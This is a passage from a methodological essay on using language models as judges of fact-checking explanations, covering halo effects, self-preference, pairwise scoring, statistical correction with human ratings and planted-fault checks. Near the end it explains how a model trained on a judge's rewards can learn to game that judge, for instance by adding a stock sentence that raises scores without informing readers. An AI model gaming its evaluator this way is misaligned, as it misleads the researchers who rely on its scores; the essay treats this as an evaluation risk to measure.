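The first two methods raised average accuracy on pairs by up to five percentage points over the ordinary ten-point scale. This comparison favors the ordinary scale, because coin tosses decided its many ties. A judge that gets 40% of pairs right, gets 10% wrong and ties on the rest would be credited with 65% accuracy.

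None of the methods works with every judge. The first two failed with Prometheus, a model trained specifically for scoring, because it didn't follow the new prompts. Probes need training data and access to the model's internals, which rules out judges available only through a company's interface, such as ChatGPT. Weighting can't correct general leniency. If a judge assigns nearly all its probability to a score of 5 for a circular argument, the weighted score will also be close to 5.

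### Four scores in one reply

Asking for all four scores in one reply risks a halo effect, because the judge's impression of one quality can affect its scores for the others.

In its main runs, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* asked its judges about one criterion per call. In other runs, the judge read all the criteria at once and returned a verdict on each. The researchers consider separate calls better, citing studies of halo effects in people and of related effects in language models. Haldar and Hockenmaier also used a separate prompt for each criterion.

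The published averages for REFLEX and L-Defense are consistent with a halo effect but can't establish one. Across the seven sets of fluent explanations that both ChatGPT and people rated, ChatGPT's averages for informativeness and soundness have a correlation of 0.93. That seems high for two criteria defined so differently, but the correlation for people's averages is 0.88. Better systems may be better at both, or people may be subject to the same halo effect as ChatGPT.

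A controlled test would damage one quality and leave the others unchanged. For example, someone could add grammatical mistakes to a set of explanations without altering any fact or argument, then have the judge score both versions. The readability score should fall, but if the soundness and informativeness scores fell too, one impression would be affecting several scores. The test could be run with one call for all four criteria and again with a separate call for each, to show how much separate calls reduce this effect.

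They probably won't remove the problem completely, because the judge still reads the whole text each time, and clumsy grammar may lower the score it gives the argument.

If researchers keep the single call for reasons of cost, they can at least vary the order of the criteria. Four orders are enough for each criterion to appear once in every position:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
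| 1 | Misleadingness | Informativeness | Soundness | Readability |
| 2 | Informativeness | Soundness | Readability | Misleadingness |
| 3 | Soundness | Readability | Misleadingness | Informativeness |
| 4 | Readability | Misleadingness | Informativeness | Soundness |

If soundness averaged 4.7 when it came first (order 3) and 4.5 when it came after misleadingness and informativeness (order 1), the 0.2 difference would be due to the order. Averaging over the four orders would keep this effect from favouring any one criterion, although the scores could still influence one another within each reply.

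### Judges that score their own writing

A judge may favour text written by itself or by a related model. This is plausibly because a model assigns high probability to wording like its own, and may rate predictable text as clear and well argued. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), a study of language models for personal finance, lists this "same-family bias" among the known weaknesses of automatic judges. The study therefore used judges from several model families, but did not measure how large the bias was.

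Another response is to avoid the judge altogether. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection*, built a system that checks rumours by looking at how people reply to them on social media. A language model explains whether each reply supports, denies or questions the rumour, or merely comments on it. Since ChatGPT wrote these explanations, the team declined to use ChatGPT to judge them. (Ruichao Yang led this study, and Zhiwei Yang led the one on CofCED.)

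In the LonsRex study, by contrast, Wang and colleagues collected 316,000 fact-checked claims, had large models write 948,000 rationales for them, and trained small models on the best 200,000 rationales. One of the small models was Qwen3-4B, so the large Qwen judge was scoring a smaller model from its own family that had been trained partly on rationales the judge wrote.

This shows that self-preference could have affected the scores, not that it did. When Wang and colleagues compare the trained Qwen3-4B with the same model before training, a general preference for Qwen models should largely cancel out, but a preference for the judge's own style wouldn't, because training made the small model's writing more like the judge's. Self-preference is a more obvious concern in the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2, but DeepSeek-V3.2 got the slightly better misleadingness score on GossipCop++. If the judge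 did favour its own family, the effect was too weak to put the Qwen model ahead on that score.

The scores from ChatGPT in the REFLEX paper allow a rough check for self-preference. ChatGPT wrote four of the seven sets of fluent explanations, and versions of LLaMA-2 wrote three. If ChatGPT favoured its own writing, its scores should exceed people's ratings by more for the four sets it wrote. The table has the judge's average minus people's, calculated from the published scores:

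| Writer | Misleadingness | Informativeness | Soundness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, four sets | −0.16 | +1.08 | +1.21 | +1.10 |
| LLaMA-2, three sets | −0.27 | +1.11 | +1.22 | +1.33 |

ChatGPT scored its own explanations no more leniently on any of the four criteria. It scored LLaMA-2's more leniently on misleadingness, where a lower score is better, and on readability, mostly because it was lenient about the length and repetition of REFLEX's texts. This is only weak evidence against self-preference, because the two sets of explanations differ in many ways besides their author and different volunteers rated the REFLEX explanations.

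A better test uses two models, A and B, both as writers and as judges. Each explains the same claims and scores both sets of explanations. Self-preference is then

(A's score for A − A's score for B) − (B's score for A − B's score for B)

Suppose A gives its own explanations 4.6 and B's 4.3, while B gives A's explanations 4.4 and its own 4.5. A's explanations lead by 0.3 under judge A and trail by 0.1 under judge B, so the result is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. If A writes better explanations, that should show in both judges' scores and cancel out, as does any difference in how lenient the judges are overall. The remaining 0.4 reflects how much more each judge favours its own side than the other judge does. The test can't show which judge is responsible, but a third, unrelated judge or a sample of human ratings could help settle that.

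### Scoring explanations alone or in pairs

Leniency matters less in pairwise comparisons, because a judge that overrates everything by a point still has to choose. But the judge may prefer whichever text comes first, or the longer one. Its choices can also fail to yield a ranking, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Comparisons also take many more calls to the judge, especially if it sees each pair in both orders.

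In the five case studies they published, Kong and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of two explanations was more misleading, then swapped their order and asked again. In four cases, it picked the same explanation both times. For the claim about reopening the Canadian border, it picked explanation B both times, although according to the paper the texts had been swapped. Its second answer describes the texts as if they were still in the original order, so either the paper's labels are wrong or ChatGPT confused the two texts. A single comparison wouldn't have revealed that confusion.

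The evidence on which method is more reliable is mixed. The REFLEX study can't settle the question for human annotators, because Kong and colleagues measured agreement differently for ratings and for comparisons. For language models, Haldar and Hockenmaier's results seem to favour judging texts one at a time. When their judges chose between two chatbot conversations, or called a tie, the alphas between runs were lower than for the summaries:

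| Judge | Summaries, one at a time | Conversations, in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen made the same choice in all three runs for only 61% of the pairs. The tasks differ in more than format, though, so this isn't a fair test of the two methods. Checking a short summary against its article has a fairly definite answer, but two long conversations may be about equally good, leaving no right choice for the judge to repeat. An unstable choice between them is also less harmful than an unstable yes or no about whether a summary is accurate.

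Pointwise scoring can work well when the judge has something to check the text against. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models compare 1,994 answers with supplied correct answers and score each as no match, a partial match or a full match. Each model scored every answer twice, with the generated and correct answers in swapped order, and the final score was the average. Half of the models agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or better. In Girrbach and colleagues' study, where the judges had no correct answer, pointwise scores were high, unstable and often tied.

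Of the four criteria, misleadingness is the closest to the task in Han and colleagues' study, because the judge has the gold label. Pointwise scoring could therefore suit it, if the prompt explained how to score half-true claims and the judge compared the explanation with the label. The judge has no comparable reference for soundness or readability. For these, comparing two explanations side by side would probably reveal differences even when both would score 5, but it wouldn't show whether either was good enough to publish.

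## How should these scores be used and reported?

Suppose a researcher has to choose between the two versions of L-Defense, one with explanations by ChatGPT and one by LLaMA2. On RAWFC, the judge rates the LLaMA2 version as more informative, sound and readable, and the ChatGPT version as less misleading. Whether these ratings matter depends on what the researcher needs to know, and other tests answer several common questions better than the judge does.

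### Matching the test to the question

| Question | Test | Use of a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which system gives the right verdict more often? | Accuracy and macro-F1 against the gold labels | None |
| Does the explanation support its verdict? | Hide the verdict and guess it from the text | Can do the guessing, if it doesn't see the gold label |
| Are the statements in it true? | Compare each one with the evidence | Can do the comparing, if it has the evidence |
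| Does the conclusion follow? | Ratings by fact-checkers | A cheaper rating, which needs checking |
| Is it easy to read? | Ratings by ordinary readers | A cheaper rating, which needs checking |
| Do readers end up believing the right thing? | An experiment with readers | None |

Going by the recall figures that Bo Wang and colleagues published, the ChatGPT version was right on about 122 of the 200 test claims and the LLaMA2 version on about 120. The two versions have the same average discrepancy. A researcher who cares only about labels has no reason to prefer either, whatever their misleadingness scores.

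Checking statements takes more work because someone has to split the explanation into single statements and mark each as supported by the evidence, contradicted by it or absent from it. An explanation with five of its six statements supported scores 83%. This check would catch an invented Supreme Court ruling, which a judge using the four-score prompt might reward. If explanations cite numbered passages, hiding the citations and having someone restore them also shows whether the original citations point to the right passages.

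The remaining questions, such as whether the conclusion follows, require reading the whole text. The same judge should score both systems on the same claims, preferably one criterion at a time. Human raters shouldn't know which system wrote which text. Khan and colleagues hid the models' names from their raters and randomised the order.

The researcher should also compare the scores on just the claims where both systems gave the right verdict, so that more accurate verdicts aren't mistaken for better explanations.

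### Yes-or-no checklists

Averaging the four scores into one, with misleadingness reversed so that high is always good, can give a misleading explanation the same score as one that is merely hard to read. The Pelosi explanation for "true", for example, would leave readers believing in a court ruling that never happened. Its invented scores were 5 for misleadingness, 3 for informativeness, 2 for soundness and 4 for readability, so its average is (1 + 3 + 2 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.5. A clumsy explanation of the right verdict, with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 1 in the same order, also averages (5 + 2 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.5.

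Porbeck and colleagues, who studied explanations of software bugs, advise against reducing quality to a single measure. They propose instead a checklist of six pass-or-fail criteria, two of which need no judge. An explanation passes on readability if a standard formula puts it at or below a twelfth-grade reading level, the last year of American high school. It passes on grounding if it refers to the code at least twice, for example by line number or function name. A program can run both checks and get the same result every time, but an explanation could pass the grounding check by naming two functions and still be wrong about both.

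A checklist for fact-checking might look like this, with answers for the two Pelosi explanations:

| Question | Explanation for "true" | Explanation for "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Does it support the verdict it comes with? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it point to the gold label? | No | Yes |
| Does the conclusion follow from the reasons given? | No | Debatable |
| Does it explain where the rumour came from? | No | No |

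Each "no" identifies a fault that readers can find in the text, unlike a soundness score of 2. The "debatable" shows a drawback of this format. An argument from silence carries some weight but isn't conclusive, and Porbeck and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no answers lose such nuances. They also concede that adding up the answers, as they did to sort explanations into quartiles, treats every criterion as equally important. A checklist doesn't prevent leniency either, since their judges passed nearly everything.

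### Judges that list errors

Another kind of judge finds errors before it gives a score. TIGERScore, a language model trained to do this, lists the errors in a text and gives each a penalty between −0.5 and −5. The score is the sum of the penalties, so 0 is the best possible score. With invented penalties, it might list "treats a disagreement as a court ruling" at −4 and "gives no case or date" at −1 for the Pelosi explanation for "true", for a total of −5.

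Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, used TIGERScore on justifications that four Llama models wrote for claims from PolitiFact. They ran it three times and averaged the results. These are the scores when the models had to choose among five labels:

| Model | Without web evidence | With web evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −3.995 | −3.116 | 0.879 |
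| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.416 | −2.578 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.554 | −2.466 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.361 | −1.686 | 0.675 |

Sahitaj and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from evidence, but in their TIGERScore results the smallest model gained the most, both here and with two or three labels.

The gains are hard to interpret. The prompt for TIGERScore followed the one for the fact-checking task, so TIGERScore apparently had the web evidence only when the model writing the explanations did. Some of the improvement could come from TIGERScore having that evidence. The paper also doesn't compare the scores with human ratings.

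A total score of −4 could mean one serious error or eight trivial ones, and longer texts have more room for errors. The judge's list of errors is more useful than the total because a reader can check whether each error is real. Researchers who use such a judge should therefore publish the lists, or at least have people check a sample of them.

### Correcting the judge's average

Judges tend to be lenient, and not equally so for every system. A small set of human ratings is enough to estimate how far off the judge is and to correct its average:

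corrected mean = judge mean on all items + mean of (human − judge) on the rated items

Bo Wang and colleagues published the averages this requires, though they didn't make the correction. For soundness on RAWFC, the arithmetic is:

| | LLaMA2 version | ChatGPT version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, all 200 claims | 4.67 | 4.41 |
| Judge, the 30 rated claims | 4.67 | 4.60 |
| People, the same 30 claims | 3.37 | 3.52 |
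| Human − judge | −1.30 | −1.08 |
| Corrected mean | 3.37 | 3.33 |

The LLaMA2 version's lead on soundness shrinks from 0.26 to 0.04. The same calculation turns its lead of 0.27 on informativeness into a deficit of 0.03, and its lead of 0.13 on readability into a deficit of 0.08. The ChatGPT version's lead on misleadingness grows from 0.04 to 0.09.

People's soundness ratings alone put the ChatGPT version ahead by 0.15. The correction removes that lead because the judge gave this version 4.60 on the 30 rated claims but 4.41 overall, which suggests that the sample happened to contain some of its better explanations. This adjustment is sensible if the judge's scores distinguish this version's better explanations from its worse ones, but otherwise it only adds noise.

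The paper doesn't include the ratings of individual explanations, so we can't calculate an interval for these corrected means. An interval would almost certainly be much wider than 0.04, as the next calculation shows.

### How many human ratings are enough?

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It treats the judge's scores as predictions of what people would say and uses human ratings to remove the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no labels, the corrected estimate is unbiased however small the samples are. The rated items have to be a random sample, so a researcher can't pick the interesting ones.

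If n is the number of judged items and m the number of rated ones, and the two samples are separate, the uncertainty has two parts:

variance of the corrected mean = variance of judge's scores ÷ n + variance of (human − judge) ÷ m

Suppose that the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the differences between people and judge have a standard deviation of 1. These values are invented but not extreme for a five-point scale. The 95% intervals for one system are then roughly:

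| Judged items | Human-rated items | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | ± 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 30 | ± 0.36 |
| 200 | 120 | ± 0.19 |

Collecting four times as many human ratings nearly halves the interval, but judging ten times as many items doesn't visibly change it. The formula is only approximate for RAWFC, because the 30 rated claims are among the 200. The difference between two systems' average scores is less certain than either average, unless the judge makes similar errors on both systems' explanations of the same claim.

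*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning such studies. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) provides a Python package, evalstats, that applies the correction to common significance tests. The package gives no results with fewer than 15 human ratings.

A refinement of the method gives the judge a weight w between 0 and 1:

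corrected mean = human mean on rated items + w × (judge mean on all items − judge mean on rated items)

With w = 1 this is the formula used above, and with w = 0 the judge's scores have no effect. The more closely the judge's scores track people's, the higher the weight should be. For soundness, the LLaMA2 version gets 3.37 whatever the weight, and the ChatGPT version gets 3.52 − 0.19w, so the ChatGPT version scores higher unless w is above about 0.79. We can't work out the right weight from the published averages, so we can't use them to determine which version people would find sounder.

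As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends using a judge only if the square of its correlation with people is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. With the best weight and a very large number of judged items, a squared correlation of 0.4 makes 30 human ratings about as informative as 50 would be without the judge. At 0.2, they are only about as informative as 38. The correlation has to be calculated across single items, so the system-level figures that Kong and colleagues published can't be used for this test. Tiwari's two small judges would fall far short of 0.4.

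Researchers can make better use of a fixed number of human ratings by choosing which explanations people rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the human sample according to the judge's scores. If the judge gave 180 explanations a 4 or 5 and 20 a lower score, a researcher might have people rate 15 from each group. The correction must then weight each group by its true size. Suppose the judge's scores are 1.2 points too high in the first group and accurate in the second. The right correction is 0.9 × −1.2 = −1.08, whereas a plain average over the 30 ratings would give −0.6.

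### Significance tests on raw scores

Judging more items narrows the confidence interval around the judge's average score, which can make a biased result look certain. If the difference between the soundness scores of the two versions of L-Defense had a standard deviation of 1 across claims, the LLaMA2 version's lead of 0.26 over 200 claims would be 3.7 standard errors, giving p < 0.001 in an ordinary significance test. This would show only that the judge scores the LLaMA2 version higher, not that its explanations are sounder.

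Arawjo warns against running such tests without a correction, even when the judge agrees well with people. In simulations, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a small bias in the judge's scores is more likely to pass for a real difference when the scores have little random error.

Comparing many systems adds to the risk of mistaking chance differences for real ones. If six systems were equally good, about three of the 60 comparisons between them on the four criteria would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The evalstats package adjusts for this automatically.

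### Can the judge replace the raters?

Correcting an average doesn't make the judge's individual scores reliable. For a researcher who wants to use those scores in place of human ones, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether the judge is at least as good as recruiting another person. It needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items:

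1. Set one rater aside. For each explanation, measure how far that rater's score is from the scores of the remaining raters, and do the same for the judge.
2. Count how often the judge is at least as close as the rater, and how often the rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin.
4. Repeat this with each rater set aside in turn, with an adjustment for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

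Suppose two raters give an explanation a 3 for soundness, a third rater, who was set aside for comparison, gives it a 4, and the judge gives it a 5. The third rater is closer to the first two than the judge is. Over 100 explanations, the third rater might be closer on 30 and the judge on 25, with 45 ties. Ties count for both, so the third rater is at least as close as the judge on 75% of explanations, and the judge is at least as close as the third rater on 70%.

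The margin accounts for a judge being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. In this example, with identical scores, the judge would beat an expert (p ≈ 0.02, before adjusting for multiple tests) but not a crowdworker (p ≈ 0.25). A paper that reports a pass should therefore state the margin.

The results most relevant to the four scores come from summaries that three experts had rated from 1 to 5. None of six models passed overall without examples in the prompt, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed with four scored examples. Adding scored examples to the four-score prompt would be easy to try. Calderon and colleagues also tested each criterion separately in the runs without examples, and most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. An overall pass is therefore not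 enough to justify using a judge for every criterion.

The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the judge's score, and checks how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than a tenth. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha has to stay above 0.56 after the swap, with allowance for sampling error.

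On summaries with that level of human agreement, substituting Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65, while substituting Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.28. On a dataset about persuasiveness, no judge passed. Overall, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations, or 95 when each judge used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha among people is at least 0.2, because in their simulations even random scores could pass when people hardly agreed. This threshold would rule out "non-contradiction" from the 2020 study, which had an alpha of −0.10.

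Passing means the judge is about as good as one more rater from the same group. The judge could still have a small bias towards one system, so the average may still need correcting. If the same fluent nonsense misleads both people and the judge, neither test will detect the error.

### Planting faults

Planting faults in good explanations gets around that problem, because the researcher already knows which version is worse. Such known-group checks can cover all four scores, not just soundness. For L-Defense's explanation of the Pelosi claim, the changes might be:

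| Change | Example | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed conclusion | The last sentence says that the claim is true | Misleadingness and soundness get worse |
| Broken step | "No report mentions a ruling, so the Court must have kept it secret" | Soundness gets worse |
| Padding | A paragraph on the history of the Court's building | No score improves |
| Shuffled sentences | The same sentences in random order | Readability gets worse |
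| Harmless rewording | The same content in other words | No score changes |

The last row matters as much as the others, because a judge that lowered its score after any edit would detect every planted fault. So would a judge that gave lower scores to the editor's style. If a language model inserts the faults, the same model should write the harmless versions.

Suppose the soundness score falls for 40 of 50 explanations with a broken step and for 5 of 50 with a harmless rewording (again, invented figures). The detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%, and the false alarm rate is 10%. Reports should also give the size of the drop, because a fall from 5 to 4 counts as a detection even though a 4 still rates the broken argument as good.

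For this check, the soundness prompt should leave out the gold label, or the judge could catch a reversed conclusion without following the argument.

Planted faults are often cruder than natural ones, so failing a check that uses them is more informative than passing it. Marinov's test is a mild example of failure, because even the best method reacted only slightly to unsupported sentences.

### When the judge also does the training

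A judge's score can also serve as a training reward. The model writes several explanations of a claim, the judge scores them, and training makes explanations like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the same judge then evaluates the finished system, a higher score may mean only that the model has learned to write what that judge scores highly.

Suppose a judge adds half a point for a stock closing sentence, such as REFLEX's remark that the deficit claim leaves out important details. A model trained on that judge's scores could learn to end every explanation this way. Its average score would rise by up to half a point without telling readers anything more. Testing on new claims wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge would add the same half point there.

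Even without training, picking texts by their scores inflates the result. If a system writes several drafts and keeps the one the judge likes best, and scores and ratings have a straight-line relationship, the expected improvement is

human gain = r × (spread of human ratings ÷ spread of judge's scores) × judge gain

where r is the correlation between judge and people across drafts, and spread means standard deviation. With r = 0.5 and equal spreads, a gain of 0.4 on the judge's scale is worth 0.2 to people. Training can do worse than this, because the model may end up writing texts unlike any that people rated when r was measured.

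People have to rate the finished system's explanations, because a correction estimated from human ratings collected before training may not hold afterwards. The correction for soundness differed by 0.22 between two versions of L-Defense that were identical except for the language model. A second judge from another developer is a useful extra check, but it may have the same biases as the first.

Choosing between versions of a system is a milder form of the same problem. For example, REFLEX's main misleadingness score on RAWFC is the best of four for its LLaMA-2 model. If four versions were equally good and each score had a random error of 0.033, the best would look about 0.03 better than average by luck alone. That is less than the differences Kong and colleagues found, but choosing the version on separate claims would have avoided this possible bias.

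A judge's prompt needs to be validated on different human ratings from those used to tune it. Arawjo points out that evaluation tools rarely separate the two sets. A researcher who rewrites the prompt until the judge's scores match 30 human ratings needs new ratings to find out how well the judge works.

### What a paper should report

- The exact version of the judge, the dates of the runs, the full prompt, the settings and the number of runs.
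- What the judge received besides the claim and explanation, such as the gold label, the verdict or the evidence.
- The claims used, how the labels were merged, and how many of the judge's replies were unusable.
- Verdict accuracy, with explanation scores given separately for right and wrong verdicts.
- The distribution of each score and the average length of the explanations, as well as the means.
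- Who the human raters were, how the rated sample was chosen, and how well the raters agreed with one another and with the judge on single explanations.
- Corrected means, with intervals for the differences between systems.
- Results for planted faults and for harmless edits.
- Any part the judge played in training the system or in choosing which version to report.
- The explanations themselves, with every individual score and human rating, so that others can calculate intervals and score the same texts again when the judge is no longer available.
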